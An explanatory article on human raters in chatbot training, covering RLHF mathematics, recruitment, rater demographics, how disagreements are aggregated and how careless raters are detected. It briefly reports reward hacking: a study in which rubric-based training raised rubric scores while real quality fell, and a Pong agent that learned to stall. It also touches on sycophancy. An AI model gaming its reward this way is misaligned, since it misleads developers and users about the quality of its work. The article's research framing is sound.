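# Human Raters and Chatbot Training: Recruitment, Motivation, Bias, Cost and Ethics

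## How do people's ratings change what a chatbot says?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a chatbot on people's judgements of its answers. Before this step, developers train a language model to predict what comes next in a vast body of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting model writes fluently but has no particular tendency to help anyone. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers then turn the model into an assistant through further training, called post-training, and RLHF is one part of it.

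"Rater" here means anyone who judges a chatbot's messages so that a developer can use the judgements to train or test it. Raters also go by other names, such as annotators, labelers and data workers. Many are paid, while others are ordinary users who click a button under an answer.

### From one pick to a changed chatbot

A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so running the prompt "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" twice gives two different answers. Suppose answer 1 tells the user to blot the stain and rinse it in cold water, while answer 2 opens with a paragraph about the chemistry of wine and only mentions cold water at the end. A rater reads both and picks answer 1. This pick, called a comparison, shows which answer the rater preferred, but not why or by how much.

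Training a chatbot takes far more judgements than people could supply one at a time. The developer therefore collects thousands of comparisons on many prompts and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the score. Training adjusts the model until the answers raters picked tend to score higher than those they rejected.

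A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects scores to picks. If the two answers have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the chance that a rater prefers answer 1 is the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(\text{answer 1 preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 about 73%, and a difference of 2 about 88%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) likens this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points between two players estimates the chance that one beats the other.

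Suppose the reward model scores answer 1 at 1 and answer 2 at 0. Its penalty for this comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer the rater chose. The penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose answer 1 and 1.31 if the rater chose answer 2. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty over all comparisons, and a surprising choice moves the scores more than an expected one.

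The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score would change no prediction. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview of the method, concludes that comparisons can identify only differences in score. A score of 4 therefore means nothing by itself. A choice between two terrible answers leaves the same kind of record as a choice between two excellent ones.

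In the last step the chatbot answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. No person looks at these answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how OpenAI used the method on its GPT-3 model in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Raters ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the reinforcement learning then ran on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. If direct answers score well on every subject, the chatbot drops its preambles on every subject, not only on wine stains. This spread makes the method affordable, but it also applies to anything else the raters favoured, including small biases that training can magnify.

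A reward model is only trustworthy on text that resembles what raters judged, and an unrestrained chatbot can drift towards strange text that happens to score high. Ouyang's team therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the quantity to maximise was

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the chatbot gives that answer, now or at the start of this stage, and $\beta$ sets how strict the penalty is. If training has made an answer ten times as probable as it was, the logarithm is 2.3, and with a $\beta$ of 0.1 (a value chosen for illustration) the answer loses 0.23 points. Fresh comparisons help too. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, a program playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not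 to score any, and played extremely long, repetitive volleys.

Some methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on raters' comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes as a second standard use of the same data.

### Forms of feedback

Comparisons became the usual form of feedback largely because people find them easy. Christiano's team found that people gave consistent comparisons much more readily than consistent absolute scores. A reward model trained on comparisons also worked much better than one trained on scores for simulated robots, though neither was reliably better in Atari games. Developers can also ask raters for other kinds of feedback.

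| Form | What it tells the developer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Which of two answers the rater prefers | The reason, and whether either answer is any good |
| Numerical rating | How good the rater thinks one answer is | Whether another rater's 5 out of 7 means the same |
| Written critique | What is wrong with the answer, in the rater's words | A score; someone has to turn the prose into one |
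| Rewritten answer | What a better answer looks like | How other answers compare, and anything beyond the rater's own skill |
| Rubric (a written list of criteria) | Which of the criteria the answer meets | Whatever nobody thought to put on the list |
| Thumbs up or down | Whether a user liked an answer in real use | The reason, the alternatives, and the view of everyone who didn't click |

Developers combine several kinds of feedback. Ouyang and colleagues had raters write example answers, rank between four and nine answers to a prompt, rate each answer's quality from 1 to 7, and answer yes or no on eleven specific points, such as whether it contained made-up facts or harmful advice. Ranking is efficient because nine ranked answers yield 36 comparisons, but those 36 are much less informative than 36 separate judgements. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset,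 the reward model overfitted, meaning it fitted the training comparisons too closely to predict new ones well. The team also stopped asking whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because raters had to speculate too much about how people would eventually use the text.

For many purposes, a rewritten answer is the most informative item in the table, but the rater has to be able to write a good one. Comparisons were originally used because they only require the rater to recognise a good answer.

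### From backflips to chatbots

In the 2017 experiments by Christiano's team at OpenAI and DeepMind, which didn't involve language, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task, watched pairs of video clips lasting a second or two, and chose the better clip, usually within five seconds. With 700 of these choices, simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the task's true reward. In the best-known demonstration, the researchers themselves made 900 comparisons in under an hour, and a one-legged simulated robot learned from them to do backflips. It was unclear how anyone could have written a formula for a good backflip by hand.

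Three years later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the same loop to summaries of Reddit posts, using 64,832 comparisons. People preferred summaries from its model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those written by the posters 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate the human-written summaries, the figure was 43%. Part of the gain came from length, since the models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries. Correcting for length reduced their lead over the human-written summaries by about five percentage points.

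Ouyang's team then extended the method from one task to nearly anything a customer might type. About 40 contractors supplied the judgements used to train InstructGPT, a group of models that were the direct forerunners of ChatGPT. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. InstructGPT also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) on tasks where the answer should have used only a supplied text. Raters who had contributed nothing to the training data liked it about as much as those who had, so the model had not simply learned the quirks of 40 people. But the training raters agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons, and the researchers claimed only that the models were aligned with "the stated preferences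 of a specific group of people".

### Human ratings in 2026

Post-training now uses both human ratings and rewards that need no rater. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run code against tests, and such checkable rewards have become the dominant way to strengthen mathematical and logical reasoning, according to *Where and What to Reward?* (2026). But a developer may also care about the style or length of a correct solution, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes, and tests can't determine how much those qualities should count.

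For open-ended requests, many researchers now write a rubric for each prompt and have an AI model mark answers against it. This extends automatic training to essays and medical advice, but a rubric only approximates quality. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments in which judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges working without it preferred the answers from before the training. Training had improved the model's rubric scores, apparently at the expense of the quality the rubric was meant to measure. The other common substitute for human raters is AI feedback, in which another model compares the answers. The Bradley-Terry calculation is the same whether a person or a model makes the comparison.

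People sometimes evaluate a model even when its training used no new human ratings. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a model without new human annotations, partly because these are expensive. They reported that people preferred its creative writing to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

The large developers' own documents confirm that they still use human preferences, but give little detail. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) says that the company engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". It says post-training aims to make the model behave in line with Claude's constitution, a document setting out the values Anthropic wants it to have. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025) lists human-preference data and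 reinforcement learning data among the material used in post-training. Google also sells the technique to customers. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* explains how they can tune Gemini on their own pairs of preferred and rejected answers, for preferences that are hard to define in other ways.

OpenAI is vaguer. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists data created by vendors and experienced professionals, conversations from products such as ChatGPT, and synthetic data from earlier OpenAI models. Some of this data may well be ratings, but the summary never uses the word. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the model learned to reason through reinforcement learning, but doesn't mention raters. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says in these accounts how many comparisons it used or how much they counted relative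 to other rewards, so outsiders can't work out how much of a current chatbot's behaviour comes from human choices.

It is clearer which tasks fall to human raters and which to programs than how much of the work each does. Developers need raters less when a program can verify an answer. Human judgement matters most on tone, advice, taste and contested values, where it is also hardest to tell whether a rater judged well.

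### What the method takes for granted

RLHF treats every choice a rater makes as evidence about which answer is better. That is reasonable if the rater tried, had a preference, and based that preference on the quality of the answers.

Researchers have allowed for some carelessness from the beginning. Christiano's team assumed that people respond at random 10% of the time, so their model never predicts a choice with more than 95% confidence, however large the gap in scores. Liu and colleagues model each judgement as either careful or a coin flip. Suppose careful readers prefer answer 1 in 73% of comparisons, but half of all choices are coin flips. Answer 1 then wins only 62% of comparisons, and a reward model without any correction will still score it higher, but by 0.47 instead of the proper gap of 1.

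Raters who have no preference can't give a more meaningful rating by trying harder. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that RLHF assumes each rater has a preference and that the task captures it. They grant that this is plausible when one answer is clearly better. But a rater judging a routine greeting must still enter something, and the entry looks the same as one that reflects a real preference. Christiano's interface let people mark two clips as equally good or impossible to compare, but the usual two-way choice offers neither option.

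Raters can also firmly prefer the wrong thing. In a project before Stiennon and colleagues' work, the model learned to write summaries that raters thought were good but the researchers thought were fairly poor. Stiennon's team responded by giving raters detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. Their raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. For general-purpose chatbots, it is less obvious whose judgement raters should match. Ouyang's raters had not written most of the prompts they worked on, so when judging answers they usually had to guess what the writer had wanted.

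## Who are the raters, and does it matter who they are?

Whose judgement shapes a chatbot depends first on where the developer recruits raters. Most come through crowd platforms, research panels, data vendors or direct hiring. These routes differ in who can join and in how much the developer learns about the raters.

### Four routes into the work

A crowd platform is a website where anyone who qualifies can take small paid tasks. On Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), the best-known one, a developer can filter workers by country and by their record on earlier tasks, and often adds its own test. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) gives a typical example. The researchers opened a trial round to workers in five English-speaking countries who had at least 5,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 97%. One researcher did 17 of the tasks, and the team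 treated those answers as correct. The team then kept workers who stayed within a point of those answers, rarely disagreed much with other workers, and had probably spent a reasonable time on the instructions. Fifty-six people qualified. The procedure tests workers' reliability and doesn't require the developer to know their age.

A research panel is a pool of registered people whom researchers can invite by age, country, health or other traits. Panels can provide detailed information about raters. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, used six raters from the panel company Prolific. The researchers could report each rater's age, gender, ethnicity, country of residence, first language, job status and number of successfully completed Prolific tasks (from 31 to 1,102). They still named the raters' political leanings as a limitation, since the comments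 were about immigrants. Panels also have fewer people outside a few countries. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited through Prolific for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* and could get samples matched to the census only in the UK and the US. Prolific's workers in other countries were heavily concentrated in Europe and North America.

Data vendors recruit and manage raters and sell their work to AI developers. The developer describes the people it wants, but knows only what the vendor tells it about the people it gets. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can go wrong. The research team, mostly at Meta, asked a vendor for raters who matched the people using generative AI in five countries by age, gender, ethnicity and education. The vendor could usually invite the right mix of people, but those who finished the work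 were a different mix. In India, 69% were men. Raters over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by live video call. The instructions were in English, and raters had to explain their choices in English so that the vendor's managers could check them, which excluded anyone who didn't speak it. Education was the hardest trait to balance, and the researchers eventually stopped trying.

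A developer can also hire raters itself. Stiennon's team did this for its summaries, and built a website where it could assign particular comparisons to particular people. Direct hiring lets a team get to know each rater's work and, for specialist subjects, check a credential. The team doesn't automatically learn much about raters' backgrounds, so Stiennon and colleagues used an optional, anonymous survey, which 21 raters answered. The group was fairly varied but more likely to be White and American.

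### Two documented teams from 2022

Two papers from 2022 describe their raters in far more detail than the large developers' recent documents do.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues found candidates through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and the data vendor Scale AI. Some of the customers' prompts were likely to be toxic, sexual or violent, so the team wanted people who would notice such material and handle it well. Candidates went through four tests:

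1. They flagged sensitive passages, and the researchers compared the flags with their own.
2. They ranked several answers to real customers' prompts, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
3. They wrote answers to a few delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
4. They said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

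The company used the last question as a substitute for choosing contractors by demographic traits, which it could not legally do. The cutoffs were 75% agreement on the first two tests and a grade of 6 on the third, but the team applied them loosely and used its own judgement to make the final choice from anonymised results.

Half of these tests favor candidates who agree with the researchers. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 73% of the time, but OpenAI had selected them partly for agreeing with its researchers. An unscreened group might well have agreed less.

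For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic invited US-based MTurk workers with the platform's "Masters" qualification to chat with a model and pick the better of two replies at each turn. About 20 of these workers produced about 80% of the data. The researchers read those workers' conversations and kept working with the ones who wrote well and raised varied subjects. They guessed that people who write well also judge well, and never filtered workers by which replies they chose. The selected workers and freelancers from Upwork formed a group of about 30, who discussed difficult cases with the researchers on Slack.

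When the team later compared choices, crowd workers and Anthropic's researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Bai and colleagues had also tried having workers review one another's conversations, but this was a poor guide to quality because people who discussed harder topics got lower agreement scores. A developer who dismissed raters for disagreeing could therefore lose those who take on harder topics.

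Both teams ran voluntary surveys of their raters:

| | Ouyang and colleagues (19 replies) | Bai and colleagues, general workers (115) | Bai and colleagues, select workers (28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 44% | 52% | 46% |
| Under 35 | 74% | 25% | 46% |
| 55 or over | 5% | 16% | 0% |
| White | 32% | 82% | 68% |
| College degree or higher | 89% | 64% | 71% |

The two companies used very different people to build similar products. More than half of OpenAI's respondents described themselves as Southeast Asian. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Both groups were educated and included almost no older people, with only two of the 162 replies coming from someone aged 65 or over.

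### Recruitment in 2025 and 2026

Developers have since moved towards people with professional credentials. Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) contrasts earlier rote labelling jobs with the "white-collar" work that became more common throughout 2026, such as reviewing AI-generated work or demonstrating how an expert approaches a problem. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as brokers that supply coders, legal experts, investment bankers and journalists to companies including OpenAI and Meta. Many of these raters do the work because their other employment is scarce or insecure, including professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, and unemployed recent graduates with advanced degrees. Others have full-time jobs and rate in the evenings.

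Angelo (2026) reports in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’* that Mercor partly automates its hiring. Applicants submit a form and sit an interview with an AI, tailored to their field, and Mercor's staff review the interview afterwards. The company has advertised for private equity analysts, linguists, soccer commentators and astronomers, among others. It says it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80% of them based in the US. Contractors give an AI system small professional tasks, such as drafting a legal brief, and grade the results against detailed rubrics. Some of the work is less specialised. One contractor with a background in news and social media marketing transcribed videos and rated AI-generated ones.

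This kind of recruitment suits a developer who needs to know whether a financial memo is competent. A mostly American pool of professionals doesn't represent the people who use chatbots, and it isn't meant to. Whether that is a problem depends on how differently other people would have judged the same responses.

### Experts and laypeople

Laypeople and experts can judge answers on technical subjects very differently. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated chatbots' answers to questions written as a patient might ask them. The physicians clearly distinguished between the models, rating ChatGPT the most accurate and complete and the least likely to cause harm. The laypeople rated every model favourably, with little difference between them. The ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete also tended to be the ones laypeople found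 harder to understand. Fifteen raters are too few for firm conclusions, but a reward model trained on these lay ratings would have learned very little about medicine.

Developers sometimes hope to make up for raters' lack of expertise by averaging many ratings. This works if the raters' errors are independent and cancel out. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) tested emotional-support answers on three scales, called Soothe, Reframe and Endorse, using measures of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. Agreement between pairs of clinically trained experts was 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40. Between pairs of laypeople it was only 0.27, 0.26 and 0.08, on a slightly different measure. But the average lay rating agreed with the average expert rating at 0.53, 0.51 and 0.41, so the lay ratings contained a good deal of useful information once their random errors were averaged out.

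Averaging ratings can't remove an error that all the raters share. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared experts' ratings of summaries with the median rating from MTurk workers. Agreement was close to zero on coherence (0.02) and relevance (0.06), and worse than chance on consistency (−0.35) and fluency (−0.39). The workers' most common score was 4 on every criterion, while the experts' varied. The workers seem to have formed one general impression of each summary and used it for all four criteria. Two AI judges came closer to the experts than the workers did on three of the four criteria.

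Experts are not a gold standard for everything, though. The 0.40 on the Endorse scale came from experts, and *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that researchers should study disagreement among experts rather than only treat it as noise to remove from the data. It also matters what the raters are judging. A physician knows better than a patient whether a dose is safe, but it is much less clear that a clinician knows better than a grieving person whether an answer was comforting.

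### Country, age and politics

PRISM is the most ambitious attempt to connect ratings with the people who gave them. At the end of 2023, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They surveyed each participant about their background and what they wanted from a chatbot, then asked them to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something that mattered to their values, and two about something people in their community would argue over. Up to four models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100, and continued the conversation with the model they liked best. The study collected 8,011 conversations with 21 models. The sample still leaned White, Western and educated, and everyone in it spoke English.

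The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the US, a small Llama model fell seven in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. The ranking also depended on the subject. One model did well on controversial topics and poorly in unguided chats, while Claude 2 did the reverse. Some of this movement is noise, because when scores are nearly equal, a small change can move a model many places. With random samples of 100 people, any of the top ten models had a fairly similar chance of coming first.

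Kirk's team then asked what happens if one group chooses a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew groups of raters from the census-matched samples, gave each group its favourite model, and checked how much other people liked that model. In the US data:

- Groups of 10 chose worse models more often than groups of 100.
- Men choosing alone served the whole population less well than a mixed group.
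- A hundred White raters appeared to do slightly *better* than a representative hundred for the population as a whole, but people who weren't White ended up worse off.

The last result shows that averages can hide problems, since a developer who tracked only overall satisfaction would have seen nothing wrong with the all-White panel. No model came close to pleasing everyone. Even the most popular one was people's first choice only 45% of the time when its answer was on screen, compared with the 25% expected from picking at random among four.

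Zhang and colleagues used a much larger sample of 15,000 people, surveyed by the polling company YouGov and representative of the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four answers. For most requests, three answers differed along one of the two main dimensions that political scientists find in worldwide surveys of values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression.

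Within every country, people differed widely on both, and country itself explained little. PRISM found regional shifts, but the two studies measured different things. PRISM steered people towards controversy and ranked whole models, using small samples from most regions. The YouGov survey covered ordinary requests and measured which values people liked to see in the answers. Its result is the better guide for ordinary use, and suggests that a developer who hires a few hundred raters in each of five countries may capture less of the disagreement than one who recruits widely within each country.

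The same study suggests why recruiting varied raters may not be enough. The researchers gave the survey's requests to 21 language models, and nearly all the answers in English were secular and favoured self-expression. The range of the models' answers covered only 41% of the human participants' scores. When a model wrote four answers in the usual way, by running the same prompt four times, on average only 15% of the sets included an answer that reflected traditional values. A religious rater who sees four secular answers will pick one of them, and the record will show a preference for secular answers.

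To remedy this, the researchers told one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", and traditional values then appeared in 60% of the sets. In training experiments, models learned to favour a chosen set of values far better from these varied answers than from PRISM's original ones, even though 21 different models had written PRISM's answers. An AI judge made the choices in those experiments, so they show what models can learn from varied answers, but not what people would have chosen. The team then used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

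Age may divide raters more than politics or ethnicity does. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the US and UK each chat with two anonymous models at once and say which was better. Across 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over; in the UK it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups. The researchers work for Prolific, which sells well-described samples and so has an interest in finding that samples matter. But *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) also found that ratings of how offensive or polite a text was differed by gender, age and education in both of its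 datasets, and that the gaps between age groups were the largest. If age does matter this much, the scarcity of older raters in the 2022 surveys was a more serious problem than it might have seemed.

Other evidence suggests that raters' demographics make little difference. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), raters read short scenarios and chose the preferable of two actions. Over about 23,000 judgements, the share of choices that displayed a given trait hardly varied by nationality, age or gender. Most of these raters lived in the US or UK, and groups with similar overall shares could still have disagreed about particular scenarios. Still, the result is consistent with the YouGov survey, where much of the disagreement was between individuals rather than demographic groups.

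While these studies measure what people chose, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) tested how feedback changes the model in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*. In each pair of identical models, they trained one on feedback that was 90% Democratic and 10% Republican, and the other on the reverse. The feedback was synthetic, generated from real Americans' answers to opinion surveys. On 160 new questions where the parties disagree strongly, the two models gave different answers 41%, 21% or 12% of the time, depending on the model family. Some of those differences may be chance variation between training runs, but in all 15 runs the average difference went in the expected political direction. For the most responsive model, the difference also extended to policy areas that the training had left out.

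So raters' politics can get into a model and spread, and how far depends on how strongly the developer trains the model. With gentler training, the copies of the two models tested differed on only 3% to 4% of questions. The 90/10 split was also a deliberate stress test, more lopsided than a developer would be likely to recruit by accident.

### What to do when groups disagree

A developer first has to notice that raters disagree, which requires more than one person to judge the same comparison. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one person judge most comparisons. Unusually, Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged.

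When several raters do judge the same pair, a common practice is to keep the majority's choice. Suppose that 80% of raters enjoy a certain kind of joke about a religion, and the other 20%, who belong to that religion, always prefer a plain answer. Three raters drawn at random judge each pair. The plain answer wins only if at least two of the three come from the minority, and the chance of that is

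$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$$

A view firmly held by one rater in five now shows up in one label in ten, scattered among the rest so that it looks like carelessness. With seven raters per pair, it shows up in about 3% of labels. Extra raters normally improve the data, but here they remove more of the minority view.

Keeping every individual choice avoids this loss. The reward model can then learn that raters choose the joke 80% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.39 in the Bradley-Terry formula. But the joke has the higher score, so a chatbot trained to maximise the score will still tend to tell it. Even when the data preserves the minority's view, the developer has to decide what to do with it.

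**Weighting** is one option. Petrova's team adjusted its results so that each group counted in proportion to its share of the US and UK census. This corrects for accidents of recruitment, such as a shortage of older raters. It doesn't help the minority in the example if they really are 20% of the population, because their votes would have to count more than four times as much as the others' to change the outcome. Ouyang's team suggested that a minority group's preferences might deserve extra weight when a text disproportionately affects that group. Weighting is also limited by who was recruited. About 50 of the 1,192 Indian raters in Community Alignment were 55 or older, and all of them could work in English, so giving their answers more weight would not make them representative of older Indians.

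**Separate models** for separate groups would let everyone have the answer they prefer. Ouyang and colleagues also raised this idea, but noted that a model built for one group may still affect everybody else. It is also unclear how to divide people into groups. If Italians disagree with each other as much as the YouGov survey suggests, a model for Italy would suit many Italians badly. Groups that train their own models may also drift apart. In a small follow-up experiment by Törnberg and colleagues, two copies of a model gave different answers to 32% of contested questions when each learned only from its own political audience, and to 4% when both learned from the whole population. A single model could instead adapt to each user's stated identity, but telling Democrats and Republicans what they each want to hear is close to sycophancy.

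**Voting rules** come from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Different rules can pick different winners from the same preferences. The example could include a third answer, a joke about something else that all ten raters find acceptable. Eight of them still like the religious joke best, so it wins an ordinary vote. Under approval voting, where people mark every answer they can accept, the religious joke gets eight approvals and the other joke wins with ten. This compromise can win only if somebody has written it, which is another reason to show raters varied answers.

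Kirk's team ranked its 21 models with a more elaborate rule called Pairwise Rank Centrality. It works like an endless walk from model to model, in which each step tends to lead towards a model that people preferred to the current one. A model's score is the share of time the walk spends on it, so beating a strong rival counts for more than beating a weak one. Google's original method for ranking web pages works on a similar principle. No rule can find a favourite that most people share if there isn't one, as the 45% figure suggests, but a rule can make the developer's choice explicit. Taking a majority vote or training on an average is also a voting rule, usually adopted without discussion.

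### Written guidelines

Another option is for the developer to write down what a good answer is and have raters apply that standard instead of their own preferences. The instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluations ran to several pages. For example, if a user asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer was supposed to reject the premise, not call the matter unclear. For most tasks, raters were to put truth and harmlessness above helpfulness, unless one answer was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the stakes were low.

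There is a good case for having raters follow written guidelines instead of their own preferences. The lay raters of medical answers show how little untrained preference can be worth, and a shared standard gives raters of different ages and politics something to agree on. Anyone can also read published guidelines and object to them, which isn't possible with the unwritten preferences of 40 contractors.

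The reply is that guidelines only move the choice of what counts as a good answer from the raters to whoever writes the guidelines. Ouyang's team acknowledged this: "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The team also used its discretion to change the priorities, putting helpfulness first while raters were producing the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluation. Some researchers therefore do without guidelines. Kirk's team gave participants no definition of a good answer, and Zhang's told raters to rely on their own opinion and ignore what the company might value.

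The reply is correct, but it applies more strongly to some subjects than others. In PRISM's survey, participants rated the importance of factual, fluent and helpful answers at between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average, with fairly little variation. Whether a chatbot should reflect their own values averaged 54, and participants disagreed widely. A rule requiring accurate answers therefore overrides hardly anyone, while any rule about how to discuss abortion overrides a great many people, so it matters a lot who writes that one. Ouyang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel's proposal to seek principles that people with very different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, and they describe finding a process for this as one of the biggest open questions.

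The raters a developer should want also depend on whether they will apply a standard or say what they prefer. Raters applying a standard need skill and training, and it matters less whether they resemble the public. When the developer wants raters' own preferences, they do need to resemble the public, so a pool of screened professionals is the wrong one, however carefully they work.

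## What makes a rater careful?

Raters' choices are only useful if they read the answers before choosing. Reading two long answers properly takes minutes, so a rater paid a fixed sum per comparison can earn more per hour by skimming, and the developer sees only which answer they chose. Economists call this problem moral hazard. One side pays for effort it can't observe, so the other side has a reason to supply less of it.

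Employers often get around moral hazard by inspecting the product. If a worker labels a photo of a cat "dog", anyone can see the mistake. But if a rater prefers the shorter of two condolence letters, nobody can tell from the choice whether the rater liked it better or was just in a hurry. As Liu and colleagues point out, a developer also can't trace a fault in the finished chatbot back to one rater, because training mixes the choices of many raters, often with AI-generated data as well. They don't assume that careless raters mean to cheat, since people also guess when they are tired or don't know enough to judge.

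### Careful or coin flip

In Liu and colleagues' careful-or-coin-flip model, $\eta$ (eta) is the share of comparisons the rater judges carefully, so a rater with an $\eta$ of 0.9 flips a coin on one comparison in ten. The rater knows roughly what their $\eta$ is, but the developer has to estimate it.

One way to do so is to show the rater some comparisons twice and count how often the two choices match. Suppose that a rater who is careful both times repeats the earlier choice 90% of the time, and that a coin flip on either occasion reduces the chance of a match to 50%. If carelessness strikes independently each time, the rater is careful on both occasions with probability $\eta^2$, and the chance of a match is

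$$0.9\,\eta^2 + 0.5\,(1-\eta^2) = 0.5 + 0.4\,\eta^2$$

Someone who is careful on 90% of items will match themselves about 82% of the time, and someone who is careful on half of them about 60%. A developer who has thousands of repeats can easily tell these two people apart. With fewer repeats, luck gets in the way:

| Repeated items | Matches needed to pass | Chance that the 90% careful rater fails | Chance that the 50% careful rater passes |
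|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 25% | 17% |
| 20 | 15 | 12% | 13% |
| 40 | 29 | 4% | 7% |
| 100 | 73 | under 1% | under 1% |

Ten repeats are a poor basis for dismissing anyone, but forty are tolerable. A developer may want a finer distinction, such as Liu and colleagues' example of a company that wants raters to be careful on 95% of items and penalises those who fall below 80%. Raters at those two levels would agree with their own earlier judgments about 86% and 76% of the time, and keeping both kinds of error down to 5% would take about 150 repeats. That is about 15% of the week's work for a rater who judges 1,000 comparisons a week.

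The calculation also depends on whether a rater's carelessness the first time they see an item is independent of their carelessness the second time. Liu and colleagues' formula assumes that the rater takes either both showings seriously or neither. The match rates are then 86% and 70%, which are closer together than under independence, so the developer needs about 70 repeats instead of about 40. Independence seems reasonable if raters lose concentration at random moments. Liu and colleagues' formula fits better if a rater skips every comparison with long answers, because they will skip the same ones the second time.

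Showing raters the same item twice tests their consistency without an expert or a correct answer, and it doesn't penalise unusual tastes. But a rater who always clicks the left-hand answer will match themselves perfectly without reading anything. Swapping the two answers the second time exposes that habit, but not the habit of always picking the longer answer. A careful rater can also be inconsistent, so a low match rate doesn't prove laziness.

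### Experts, golden questions and attention checks

Companies more often have an expert judge a sample of each rater's comparisons and count how often the two agree. This works when one answer is clearly better. If 95% of careful people would prefer answer 1, and the expert also has a 95% chance of preferring it, a fully careful rater agrees with the expert 90.5% of the time and a coin flipper 50%, so about ten comparisons are enough to distinguish them. If both figures are 60%, because the choice is largely a matter of taste, the careful rater agrees with the expert only 52% of the time, and the expert would have to judge nearly 7,000 comparisons to distinguish that rater from a coin flipper.

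Real data lies between these extremes. Liu and colleagues calculated the minimum number of inspections any method would need on four preference datasets, generously assuming that the inspector knows exactly what share of people would prefer each answer. Three of the datasets required between 100 and 500 inspections per rater to reach a reasonable error rate. The fourth required far fewer because most of its comparisons were clear. A company that can afford to have experts redo several hundred comparisons per rater might as well hire the experts as raters, though it would then have to check their work too.

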